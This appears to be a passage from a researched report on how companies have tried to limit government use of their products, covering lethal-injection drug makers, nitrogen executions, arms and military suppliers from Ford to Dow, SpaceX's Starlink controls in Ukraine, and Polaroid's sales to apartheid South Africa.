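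Alvogen had more success with a lawsuit in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier on 11 July 2018 with midazolam, the opioid fentanyl and a paralytic. Alvogen, which made the midazolam, had warned the state that it did not allow this use, and it sued the day before the execution. It alleged that the prison department had bought the drug through an ordinary distributor and had it delivered to Las Vegas, far from the execution chamber at Ely, to hide its purpose. Alvogen no longer owned the drug once it had sold it to a distributor, so it had to argue that Nevada had bought it in bad faith and could not keep it. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez halted the execution a few hours before it was due, and in September she barred the state from using Alvogen's midazolam. Dozier, who had given up his appeals and wanted to die, killed himself in January 2019. Nevada has not executed anyone since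 2006.

Fresenius Kabi tried a similar argument in Nebraska a month after Alvogen's first ruling, and lost. It believed it had made two of the four drugs the state planned to use to execute Carey Dean Moore, and that Nebraska could have got them only through a breach of the company's distribution contracts. It claimed damage to its reputation and business, and said it took no position on capital punishment. The prison director, Scott Frakes, denied deceiving anyone and said he had bought the drugs from a licensed American pharmacy. Judge Richard Kopf refused to stop the execution. He held that the state's interest in carrying out the sentence outweighed the possible harm to the company, in a state whose voters had restored the death penalty in 2016. The appeals court agreed, and Nebraska executed Moore on 14 August 2018, its first execution in 21 years.

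Evidence of concealment seems to explain much of the difference between Nevada and Nebraska. Alvogen could point to its own warning and to an odd delivery address, while Fresenius Kabi had only an inference from its contracts. Even good evidence was not enough in Arkansas, where a wholesaler that had dealt directly with the state and could produce its salesman's text messages still lost in the higher court. Companies also have little time to sue, because they must first find out whose drug the state holds, and they usually learn this only when an execution is near, if a secrecy law lets them learn it at all.

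### Why one willing seller is enough

Frakes told the court that he had approached at least 40 possible suppliers in six states and found one that would sell. One was sufficient, and some arithmetic shows how hard it is for an industry to prevent that. Dyer had counted 25 approved manufacturers that opposed the use of their drugs in executions by 2016. Suppose that each of 25 makers decides for itself and refuses with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times:

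0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

So a state would face a complete refusal only 7 per cent of the time, even though any single maker is very likely to refuse. If each of the 25 makers refuses with probability 0.99, all of them refuse about 78 per cent of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78), and at least one sells more than one time in five. For even odds of a complete refusal, each maker would have to refuse about 97 per cent of the time.

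The calculation assumes that the makers' products are interchangeable. An execution takes only a few vials, so a leak from one maker can supply a state for months. The calculation also assumes that the makers decided independently, but they dealt with the same campaigners, had similar worries about investors, and in some cases copied one another's wording. These links made unanimity far more likely, which probably helps to explain how the makers reached a common position. If all 25 had followed the same cue, there would have been a 90 per cent chance that they all refused.

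Sellers further down the supply chain were under much less pressure to stick together. There are thousands of wholesalers, hospital suppliers and compounding pharmacies, and no campaigner or pension fund had ever contacted most of them. Secrecy laws weaken the pressure further, since a pharmacy that sells anonymously doesn't have to worry about what other sellers would think.

### New mixtures

States that ran out of one drug could often switch to others. On 16 January 2014 Ohio executed Dennis McGuire with midazolam and the painkiller hydromorphone, a combination no state had used before. McGuire gasped repeatedly and took about 25 minutes to die. In July 2014 Arizona gave Joseph Wood fifteen doses of the same two drugs over almost two hours. Nebraska was the first state to use fentanyl in an execution, as part of the mixture it gave Moore.

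Florida's substitution lasted longest. In August 2017 the state replaced midazolam with etomidate, a short-acting anaesthetic. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company whose scientists had discovered etomidate, objected but could not withhold the drug because it no longer made it. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026), all 20 of Florida's executions in the year to 19 November began with etomidate.

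Among the other states on the same list, Texas, Arizona, Indiana and Tennessee used pentobarbital alone in 12 executions, and Alabama and Oklahoma used midazolam as the first drug in seven. Akorn, Pfizer and others had restricted midazolam years before. Either Alabama and Oklahoma had found a maker or middleman not bound by the restrictions, or somebody was breaking a contract. The two states' secrecy makes it impossible to tell which.

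### Nitrogen and the firing squad

States could also execute people without drugs. Oklahoma was the first to authorize execution by nitrogen, in 2015, but Alabama was the first to use it. Alabama had tried to execute Kenneth Smith by injection in November 2022 and given up when staff could not connect the intravenous lines. On 25 January 2024 it executed him by pumping nitrogen into a mask strapped to his face, depriving him of oxygen. State officials had predicted that he would lose consciousness in seconds, but witnesses saw him shake and writhe for several minutes.

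Gas companies, like the drug makers, then refused to supply nitrogen for executions. Airgas had already said that doing so was inconsistent with its values, and by March 2024 Air Products and Matheson had also barred this use of their gas. But they had much less control over supply than the drug makers, because nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, factories buy it for welding and food packaging, and a business can produce its own with an on-site generator. Alabama executed two more men with nitrogen that year and four in 2025. Louisiana used it to execute Jessie Hoffman in March 2025, its first execution in 15 years.

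States faced other legal challenges over nitrogen. Anthony Boyd asked Alabama to execute him by firing squad instead, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had refused Boyd "the barest form of mercy" (quoted in Dallas 2026, *There was a surge in executions in 2025*). Dallas noted that two of the Court's three written dissents in such cases that year concerned nitrogen, and thought the justices might soon hear a full case on it. As of 19 November 2026, no state had used nitrogen that year, and Alabama had gone back to injection.

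A state needs rifles, ammunition and volunteers for a firing squad, and no manufacturer can keep it from getting them. Fortune (2026) counts five states that allow the method: Idaho, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. South Carolina shot Brad Sigmon on 7 March 2025, the first such execution in the country since 2010, and two more men later that year. All three had chosen the firing squad. Sigmon's lawyer said he did so because the state, which has a secrecy law meant to protect lethal injection, would tell him so little about its pentobarbital.

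Idaho went further and made the firing squad its main method of execution from July 2026. Even there, opponents have looked for a company to pressure. In March 2026 they gathered outside Cator Ruma and Associates, a Boise engineering firm that had a contract to design the state's new execution chamber (Miami Herald, 2026).

### Federal help since January 2025

The federal government had already lost a supplier. In 2019 it secured a source of pentobarbital, the Connecticut company Absolute Standards, and it executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. The company's president later told two state lawmakers that it had stopped making the drug in December 2020 and had "no intention" of resuming, the Death Penalty Information Center reported. On 15 January 2025 Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the federal pentobarbital procedure, citing uncertainty about whether the drug caused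 needless pain.

President Trump reversed course five days later with an executive order, *Restoring the Death Penalty and Protecting Public Safety* (2025). It told the attorney general to take "all necessary and lawful action" to ensure that every state with capital punishment had enough drugs for lethal injection. The order did not mention compelling manufacturers to sell, and it left the attorney general to work within existing law and budgets.

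In April 2026 the Justice Department directed the Bureau of Prisons to bring back pentobarbital and to add other methods, such as the firing squad. In its accompanying report, *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* (2026), the department also discussed electrocution and lethal gas, and complained that activists had set out to make relatively painless drugs unobtainable. The Jerusalem Post quoted the department as wanting to be able to carry out executions "even if a specific drug is unavailable", which suggests that it was not sure of a secure supply of pentobarbital.

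None of this has yet led to a federal execution. Only three people remain on federal death row, and none of them has exhausted their appeals, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). There is also no public evidence that the attorney general has delivered drugs to any state.

### Tennessee and Indiana in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, who had spent over 30 years on death row for murder. Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital, and officials stopped the attempt nearly two hours after it began. Pike is the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive lethal injection drugs and live, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution*. Governor Bill Lee ordered an outside review and said the state would not carry out its other scheduled execution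 that year, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026).

The evidence so far suggests that the manufacturers' refusal did not cause the failure of Christa Pike's execution, although Tennessee turned to pentobarbital when other drugs had become hard to buy. Pike's lawyers had predicted a failure because of a health condition and had asked for hanging instead, as Sweeney (2026) recalled in *Witnessing the Failed Execution of Christa Pike*. They now believe that the drug pooled in her arms and never properly entered the bloodstream, according to Miller and Mesa (2026) in *Map of States With Most Executions*. If so, the injection failed, and a factory-made drug would not have prevented that. Blakinger (2026), in *Why Tennessee's Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere*, called it the third Tennessee execution to go wrong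 in 14 months and gave the poor health of ageing prisoners as one reason. A fault in the drug remains possible and is hard to rule out because the state wants to keep its supplier secret.

The dispute in Indiana was about the supplier. Early in October 2026 the state had no drugs for the execution of Jeffrey Weisheit on 5 November, according to *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt* (Smith, 2026). On 29 October it received six vials of pentobarbital, for which it paid $275,000. State law keeps the seller's name secret, but Weisheit's lawyers said they had found it on an invoice that officials had not properly blacked out.

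The pharmacy named as the supplier was Pharmaneek, which the state's own regulators were investigating, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*. The lawyers said inspectors had found unlabelled bottles and expired drugs there, and that the prison department had paid Pharmaneek a day after the pharmacy board ordered it to show why it should not close at once. They also said a hospital would have paid $9,000 for the same drugs, about a thirtieth of what the state paid. Indiana confirmed the payment but not the supplier. Its Supreme Court declined to stop the execution by three votes to two, and Weisheit died at 12:45 that morning.

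The drug makers' restrictions are a plausible explanation for the high price, but nothing in the record establishes that they caused it. A single seller can charge a buyer facing a deadline a great deal, whatever caused the scarcity, and a pharmacy may want a premium for the risk of exposure. The purchase does suggest that, 21 months after the president's order, a state that wanted pentobarbital still had to find its own supply.

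### Did executions fall?

Executions fell, but most of the fall came too early for the manufacturers to have caused it. Executions reached a modern peak of 98 in 1999 (iNFOnews, 2025) and had dropped to 46 by 2010. Lundbeck introduced the first working distribution controls in July 2011, so about three-fifths of the drop from the peak to the low of 11 in 2021 came before any manufacturer had enforced a restriction.

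The states carried out 324 executions in the 2010s, the decade in which drug makers stopped supplying drugs for lethal injection. Of these, 317 were by injection, six by electrocution and one by firing squad. The states kept using lethal injection despite the refusals, though they changed which drugs they used.

Texas provides a rough check on whether drug shortages caused the rest of the decline. It switched from thiopental to pentobarbital in 2011 and always had enough of one or the other to continue executions, yet the number it carried out fell from 17 in 2010 to seven in 2016. That drop of 10 was more than a third of the national decline of 26 over the same period. The more likely causes in Texas are that courts granted more stays, prosecutors sought fewer death sentences, and juries imposed fewer.

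New death sentences fell from well over 100 a year in the early 2000s to 22 in 2025, the figure in JURIST's *US juries increasingly rejecting death penalty* (2025). This decline affects executions slowly, because the median wait between sentence and execution was 25 years on the Death Penalty Information Center's list for 2026. Today's juries are therefore mostly reducing the number of executions in the 2040s and 2050s.

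Litigation and politics worked faster than the companies' refusals. A lawsuit over procedure stopped executions in California in 2006, before any drug was scarce, and Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in 2019. California has 548 people on death row, the most of any state, and in November 2026 Newsom announced plans to commute more than 500 of their sentences. Virginia, once among the states that executed the most people, abolished the death penalty in 2021. The pandemic also delayed executions in 2020 and 2021, so the low point was lower than it would otherwise have been.

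The effect of refusal is clearest in individual states. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes the long gaps in South Carolina and Louisiana to a lack of drugs. The case is strong for South Carolina, where officials said they had made more than 1,300 inquiries in search of a supplier. The campaign group's account needs correcting on one point, because the gap there ended in September 2024 with an injection of pentobarbital. The state had passed a secrecy law in 2023 and found a seller within months. It then executed seven men in 14 months, and none in 2026 up to 19 November. It looks as though the state was clearing a backlog, which would mean that refusal delayed those deaths by years but did not prevent them.

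Louisiana is a weaker example. It executed only three people between 2000 and 2010, when drugs were easy to get, so the shortage may have prevented few executions there.

The effect has lasted longer in Ohio, which last executed anyone in July 2018. In 2019 Governor Mike DeWine said he feared that drug companies would stop selling Ohio medicines for its patients if it used their products in executions, the same threat that had made Missouri give up propofol. DeWine has postponed executions ever since and said that lawmakers would have to choose another method. His own doubts about the death penalty may have made that conclusion easier to reach.

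The recent rise came almost entirely from one state.

| Year | United States | Florida | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 2024 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 2025 | 47 | 19 | 28 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 39 | 20 | 19 |

The 2025 total was the highest since 2009. Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the only reason for the increase was the record number of executions Governor Ron DeSantis had scheduled. This slightly overstates Florida's role, because the state accounts for 18 of the 22 additional executions. Dallas also attributed the increase to the Trump administration's support for the death penalty and the end of pauses on executions in states such as Arizona. The Supreme Court denied every request to postpone an execution that year.

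A governor who signs enough death warrants can thus set a record for executions while the manufacturers' restrictions are in full force, provided the state has a drug that works for its purposes, as Florida has had since 2017. In other states, executions were running below the 2025 pace even before Tennessee failed to execute Pike, a decline that the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026) had noted in August. A Gallup poll taken after that attempt put public support for the death penalty at 49 per cent, the lowest since 1971.

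## Have arms makers and military suppliers limited what armed forces may do with their products?

A drug maker can object that an execution misuses its medicine, but an arms maker can't make the same argument about killing, because it designs weapons to kill or threaten people and its customers buy them for that purpose. Officials relied on this difference in the Anthropic dispute. Hegseth reportedly told the company that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys.

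The history of weapons sales mostly supports Hegseth. Suppliers have often left a line of business or refused a customer, but examples of suppliers that delivered a weapon and then kept a say, on moral grounds, in how the buyer used it are much harder to find. The clearest case of control after delivery is SpaceX, which could limit the satellite internet service it supplied to Ukraine because it ran the satellites.

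### Henry Ford refuses Britain

In June 1940 Britain wanted far more Merlins, the Rolls-Royce engines in its Spitfire and Hurricane fighters, than its own factories could make. The United States was still neutral. Henry Ford had just offered to build 1,000 aeroplanes a day if the American government let him do it his way, and the Treasury secretary called Ford's son Edsel to Washington to discuss what the company might make. According to Time's *Ford's Rolls-Royces*, Edsel tentatively agreed to make 6,000 Merlins for Britain and 3,000 for the United States. Lord Beaverbrook, the British minister of aircraft production, announced the contract as settled and forecast that deliveries would start early in 1941, as the Auckland Star's *From Ford Company* (1940) reported.

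Henry Ford then overruled his son. On 2 July a British minister told the House of Commons that the talks had failed because Ford had stipulated that any engines he built must be "solely for the defence of the United States" (Hansard, 1940). Ford was willing to make military engines and objected only to supplying Britain. The whole deal collapsed, including the engines meant for the United States.

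Britain got its engines from the Packard Motor Car Company instead. Within about a week of Ford's refusal, William Knudsen, who ran industrial production for the American defence commission, offered Packard the whole order of 9,000. Time reported that Packard's president spoke of spending $30 million on new tools, hiring 14,000 men and reaching 840 engines a month within 15 months. Britain offered to pay for the new plant, according to Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943). Packard signed in September and had its first engines running in August 1941. Britain waited perhaps half a year longer than Beaverbrook had promised, though his schedule, which had production starting within a month, was probably too optimistic. Packard eventually built about 55,000 Merlins, six times the order Ford had turned down.

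Ford's name was still tied to the engine, because his British subsidiary made more than 30,000 Merlins in Manchester. In Michigan he soon put 300 men to work on aircraft without an order from anyone, and *Time*'s *Ford and Aircraft* reported that one group was designing a Ford engine as well as improvements to the Rolls-Royce. The company later built bombers at Willow Run, and Michigan Tech's history of the plant begins with Ford's isolationism and the cancelled engines. By the time the plant was building bombers, Ford's condition that he would sell only to his own government no longer let him know who would end up with the goods, because the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the president send American arms to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States.

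### Heckler & Koch's green countries

In spring 2016 Heckler & Koch, the German maker of rifles and submachine guns, adopted a standing policy of not bidding for new contracts outside "green countries", meaning stable democracies with little corruption that belonged to NATO or were close to it. The company did not announce the policy. According to DW, it put the policy towards the end of an annual report published in March 2017 and confirmed it when shareholders asked that August. The Independent listed Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Brazil and India among the countries the policy ruled out. It also ruled out Turkey, a NATO member that the company rated "yellow".

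The definition of green countries has since changed. In its accounts for 2024, Heckler & Koch described them as the members of NATO and the European Union, plus Switzerland, New Zealand, Australia and Japan. On a case-by-case basis, it may also supply South Korea and Ukraine, which the German government classes as partners.

Ethical concerns were at most part of the motive. The manager quoted by The Independent cited the difficulty of getting export permits for other countries and the company's image. Its image and its ability to get permits had both suffered. German prosecutors had pursued company employees over rifles that reached Mexican states to which Germany had forbidden sales, and in 2019 a Stuttgart court ordered the firm to give up €3.7 million from that trade. Under the policy, Heckler & Koch mostly gave up sales it would have struggled to get permission for. The policy also did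 nothing about weapons already abroad. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had its own factory making the company's G36 rifle under licence. The company's remaining control over that factory came from supplying parts, which required the German government's approval.

### Motorola and the landmine makers

In mid-1996 the American electronics company Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" not to sell parts knowingly for antipersonnel mines, the kind that go off when a person steps on them. It sent its plants a forty-page manual on how to apply the rule. In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia had recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese landmine that contained a Motorola chip, and the company had begun an internal investigation. In May 1996 the campaign group Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were also in two American mine systems, Volcano and Gator, and an audit confirmed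 this. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) dates the pledge to June 1996 in one place and July in another, but the company's notice to employees reached the group on 17 July.

Human Rights Watch then wrote to the 47 American companies it could link to these mines, asking each to renounce future work on them. Half of those that replied agreed, and half did not.

| Response by April 1997 | Companies |
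|---|---|
| Renounced future work on antipersonnel mines | 17 |
| Declined in writing | 17 |
| Did not reply in writing | 13 |
| Total asked | 47 |

By March 1998 two more had renounced, which left 28 that had not, according to Hogendoorn (1998), in *Fields of Nightmares*.

Many of the 17 borrowed Motorola's wording, much as drug makers later borrowed one another's. Most were component makers, though Hughes Aircraft, which had won $58.6 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines, also signed. Alliant Techsystems, the largest American producer with $336 million in contracts, refused. Its chief executive called it irresponsible to suggest that companies like his had contributed to the world's landmine problem. Raytheon no longer made anything for mines but also declined, because it generally did not formally renounce lines of business. AAI wrote that it had no intention of making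 mines, but when Human Rights Watch congratulated it, the company asked the group to leave its name off the list.

The strength of each company's promise depended on what it sold. Vishay, which made standard electronic parts, replied that it sold many of them through distributors and often didn't know who the final customer was or how the parts would be used. Motorola had the same difficulty, so its rule covered only parts that it knowingly sold for mines. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota firm, had moulded parts specifically for mines, so it could make a promise that anyone could check. It told its customer that it would stop and arranged to send back the tooling.

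The pledges did not deprive the Pentagon of any mine it wanted at the time. The last large contracts had ended in 1996, the stockpile was full, and the Pentagon planned no purchases until at least 2004. Human Rights Watch also found that mines did not seem to bring in a significant share of any American company's income. It sought the pledges to keep firms out of future production and to stigmatize the weapon while governments negotiated a ban. More than 120 countries signed that ban in December 1997, but the United States did not.

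### Why General Electric left nuclear weapons work

Campaigners cite General Electric (GE) to show that consumers can push a company out of the arms business. The American group Infact launched a boycott of GE on 12 June 1986 because of the company's work on nuclear weapons. GE announced in November 1992 that it would sell its aerospace division, which did that work, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. Infact ended the boycott in April 1993, when the sale was complete.

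Infact's director, Kathryn Mulvey, said in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that the group put pressure on GE's medical equipment business because hospitals buy expensive machines and doctors could see the contradiction between selling scanners and making warheads. She said the group documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales and believed the total was in the hundreds of millions. Nuclear weapons fell from about 11 per cent of GE's revenue in 1986 to about 4 per cent shortly before the sale.

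In November 1992, *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) explained the sale by GE's practice of keeping only businesses that ranked first or second in their markets, and did not mention the boycott. GE had sold its consumer electronics arm on the same principle five years earlier. With the Cold War over and military budgets shrinking, a GE spokesman acknowledged that the industry's prospects had influenced the decision. GE's annual revenue was then $60.2 billion, so the loss Infact documented would have been about 0.12 per cent of revenue even if it had all fallen in one year.

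Mulvey's answer was that analysts thought GE could have taken a larger share of the shrinking market, and that its choice not to try showed the boycott had changed its calculation. That is possible, but GE's conduct before and after the sale doesn't suggest that it was acting on moral objections to weapons. It sold the radar and satellite work along with the nuclear work, though nobody had boycotted GE over the radar or satellites. It took $1 billion of the price in Martin Marietta preferred stock and two seats on the buyer's board. It held preferred stock until 1997, when it exchanged the shares for other businesses, as the Los Angeles Times' *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units* reported. In January 1997 it also refused to rule out making landmine parts. GE's *Military products* (2021) still described how the company obtained approval for its military sales.

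The government lost nothing, since the division kept working for it under a new owner. Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, called the sale a reason for "rejoicing in the streets", but conceded that GE had not yet met two of the boycott's main demands. Infact did get GE out of the business, but it is doubtful that it did so any sooner than the end of the Cold War would have.

### Dow keeps making napalm

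Dow Chemical faced similar pressure but decided to keep supplying napalm, an incendiary jelly. In 1965 the US Air Force wanted a new form of napalm that contained the plastic polystyrene, and Dow, a leading polystyrene producer, won a contract. As photographs of burned Vietnamese civilians spread, protesters boycotted Dow's plastic wrap and held more than 200 campus demonstrations, many of them against its recruiters.

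In 1967 Dow's president, Herbert Doan, explained in the company's magazine why it made napalm. He said Dow believed it should make what "our fighting men need in time of war" when it was able to. It was not doing so for the money, he said, because napalm had brought in about $5 million the previous year, less than half of one per cent of sales, and would bring in about half that share in 1967. Critics had compared Dow with the German industrialists who said at Nuremberg that they were following orders. Doan replied that Dow had made its own moral judgement of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said it would stop if "despotic leaders" took the country away from its historic purposes, and that it was willing to have history judge its choice.

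Dow claimed the right to refuse to supply napalm but chose not to use it. It made some effort to find out how the military used napalm. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the company that the military did not use it indiscriminately, and Doan published this assurance. Dow had no way to check it and did not ask for a contract term limiting the targets. In 1969 Doan told protesters he would try to get out of the contract if they could prove that napalm was falling mainly on civilians, but the two sides never agreed on what would count as proof.

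Doan's argument from the soldiers' needs was stronger than his critics allowed, because by 1967 Dow was the only company making napalm for the military. If it had stopped overnight, the troops would have gone short for a while. It was weaker as a reason to carry on for years, since other companies had made napalm before and could do so again. In May 1968 campaigners made their case to Dow's board, which voted to renew the contract. Dow lost the next competition in June 1969 and ceased production, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. The protests did not end Dow's napalm work, then, and neither did the company's conscience. A competitor offered better terms. (Agent Orange, the herbicide Dow also made for the war, was a different matter, because the government could compel its production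 by law.)

### Limits that armed forces accept every day

Military buyers accept many limits from their suppliers. An aircraft, for example, comes with a flight manual that gives its maximum speed and load and the weapons it can safely carry. The manufacturer works out most of these limits, but the military's own engineers approve them. In an emergency, a commander can accept the risk of exceeding them, which can damage the airframe or void the warranty.

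Other limits protect the supplier's income. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the government's rights in drawings and technical data depend largely on who paid for development. If the government paid the full cost, it can use the data as it likes and give them to anyone. If the company paid, the military can use the data itself but generally cannot pass them to a rival manufacturer or an outside repair firm except in an emergency. If the two shared the cost, the government can use the data for its own purposes, including competitive contracts, and usually gains unlimited rights after five years.

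These terms can keep equipment out of use. In 2019 Elle Ekman, a logistics officer in the US Marine Corps, described in the New York Times how Marines in Japan shipped engines they might have repaired there back to contractors in the United States. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek contract terms that would let it repair its own equipment. Congress considered adding a similar right to that year's defence bill but dropped it in December after contractors objected.

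Suppliers' terms affect combat most directly when the product is software. When the US government buys commercial software, it normally accepts the licence the company gives the public, unless the licence conflicts with federal law or does not meet the government's needs. The rule spares officials from renegotiating the terms of everyday products such as word processors. It also means that a technology company's usage policy can enter a military contract as part of the standard terms.

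Unlike ethical limits, these limits apply whatever the mission's purpose. An aircraft's maximum load is the same for a relief flight and a bombing raid, and a company that withholds its drawings does so whether the customer is defending a city or shelling one. The government can also usually pay to remove such a limit, by buying the data or financing a redesign. An ethical limit depends on who the target is or what the operation is for, so somebody has to judge each case. The military has most of the facts and is unlikely to share them so that a supplier can decide. Arms makers rarely ask to make these judgments, probably because they would then share the blame for every strike they allowed.

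The difference between commercial and moral restrictions is less clear from the customer's side. A force that can't repair a missile is in the same position whether the supplier's motive was profit or principle. A supplier can also present a moral objection as a technical limit, and the customer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Starlink and the drone boats at Sevastopol

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, had this ambiguity. Users connect through a dish to a network of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX can locate each dish and decides in which areas the service works, a practice called geofencing, so it keeps control of the product after delivery. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink for communications at the front. SpaceX, allied governments and private donors shared the cost.

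On the night of 16 September 2022 Ukraine sent drone boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. A year later Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk denied it, saying that the service had never worked there and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

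Isaacson corrected himself in a post reproduced in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, writing that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea, but it did not. According to a later Fortune (2023) story, he added that he had wrongly thought Musk made the policy that night, and that Musk now said it was already in force. Ukrainians who took part gave a different account in Euromaidan Press' *UP*, saying the connection stopped abruptly 70 kilometres from the target and nobody could persuade Musk to restore it.

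The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A boat that crosses the edge of a geofence loses its signal at once, which looks to its operator as if somebody had turned the service off. More importantly, both sides agree that Ukraine asked for coverage during a military operation and Musk refused because of the operation's purpose.

Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'* reported that Musk also called Starlink a "civilian system" whose terms of service banned offensive military use. The terms included a warning that adapting the equipment for military purposes could bring it under American arms export law. Musk added that US sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without the government's approval. If so, SpaceX had a legal reason to refuse, though his remark about complicity suggests he would have refused anyway.

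The refusal prevented one surprise attack, but Ukraine modified the boats and struck Sevastopol on 29 October, six weeks later. Reuters made a more serious allegation in July 2025, reporting that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. It said that soldiers lost contact with their drones and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, SpaceX withdrew service that an army was using in battle, which Isaacson had wrongly said it did off Crimea.

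### The Pentagon buys the right to set the terms

In a September 2022 letter, SpaceX also told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for Ukraine's Starlink service indefinitely, and estimated that the next twelve months would cost nearly $400 million. When the letter became public in October, Musk said SpaceX would keep providing the service for free.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon. She accepted that soldiers used it to communicate, but objected to Ukraine using it to control drones, and said SpaceX had taken steps to restrict this, without describing them. The distinction between communicating and controlling drones was finer than most suppliers attempt, because the same dish can carry a medic's message and a bomber drone's video. It was also hard to enforce. Ukrainian officials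 said at the time that they had seen no disruption, and Ukrainian units kept fitting dishes to some of their larger drones.

On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it would not disclose the price or terms. According to Isaacson's biography, SpaceX had by then arranged for American agencies to pay for more of the service, with the military working out the conditions of use. The company had also created Starshield, a version that government customers could use as they chose. Musk no longer wanted to be the person Ukrainian generals telephoned in the middle of an attack, and the sale left decisions about use to the US government.

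That September, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said that if the military was going to rely on commercial systems in operations, it needed assurance that they would be available. Without that assurance, he said, they were a convenience for peacetime. A military that relies on a service a company can switch off needs a contract saying when the company may do so.

Despite the contract, SpaceX still controlled the ordinary terminals that made up most of Ukraine's supply. In March 2025 Musk wrote that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised never to do so. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Europe had no other supplier of comparable size, so Musk's promise was the main protection many Ukrainian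 units had against a shutoff.

By 2026 SpaceX was using its control over Starlink to help Ukraine. Russian forces had been smuggling in Starlink dishes and by January were mounting them on attack drones, where they are much harder to jam than a radio link. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help. The company first cut off terminals moving above a set speed, which stopped drones in flight. In early February it and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist, so that only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities would work in the country. Musk said on 1 February that the measures against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked. Russian units lost communications along the front, as did Ukrainian units that had not yet registered their dishes. When Ukraine regained ground in the south later that month, analysts at the Institute for the Study of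 War thought its troops were probably exploiting the blackout.

SpaceX went from refusing a Ukrainian operation in 2022 to enforcing a list that the Ukrainian government helps to draw up. The speed limit and the whitelist work the same way as the geofence off Crimea, and SpaceX could still withdraw service from any terminal on the list. Ukraine has not found a workaround for that, because although it could modify a few boats in six weeks, it cannot build its own satellite network during a war.

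## When have companies cut off police, security services or foreign governments?

SpaceX could enforce Starlink's boundaries because it ran the network and knew where each dish was. Companies that supply police forces and intelligence agencies seldom know as much, because a camera, a DNA kit or a block of cloud storage works the same way for every customer, and an agency has no reason to tell the seller how it uses the product. Polaroid, Thermo Fisher, Amazon and Microsoft all acted only after employees, researchers or journalists publicly described what the customer was doing.

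### Polaroid and the South African passbook

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, Black South Africans had to carry a passbook, a twenty-page document recording where they lived and where they could work or travel. Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa* puts the number of people who had to carry one at fifteen million. Anyone caught without a passbook faced a heavy fine or up to a month in jail with hard labour.

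Each book contained a photograph, and Polaroid, the Massachusetts maker of instant cameras, sold a system called the ID-2 that produced identity pictures quickly. It had introduced the ID-2 at an international police convention in Hanover in 1966, according to Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at the company, and her partner Ken Williams, who also worked there, came across evidence that South Africa's government was using the ID-2, as Hunter recalled on Democracy Now! (2013). They formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that the company leave South Africa and give its profits from the country to African liberation movements.

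Polaroid at first denied any problem. In a memorandum quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, an assistant secretary of the company wrote that there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government used the ID-2 to implement apartheid. Polaroid had sold every unit to an independent South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch, which was supposed to resell them to industrial firms for employee badges. The workers replied that the army, the air force and the department that photographed Black people for passbooks had all bought units. Both statements could be true, since Polaroid sold only to the distributor.

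In early October more than 200 people, most of them employees, rallied outside Polaroid's offices. Two weeks later the company announced that it would stop any sales that might directly or indirectly serve apartheid, as the Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported. The movement thought this inadequate and on 27 October called for a worldwide boycott.

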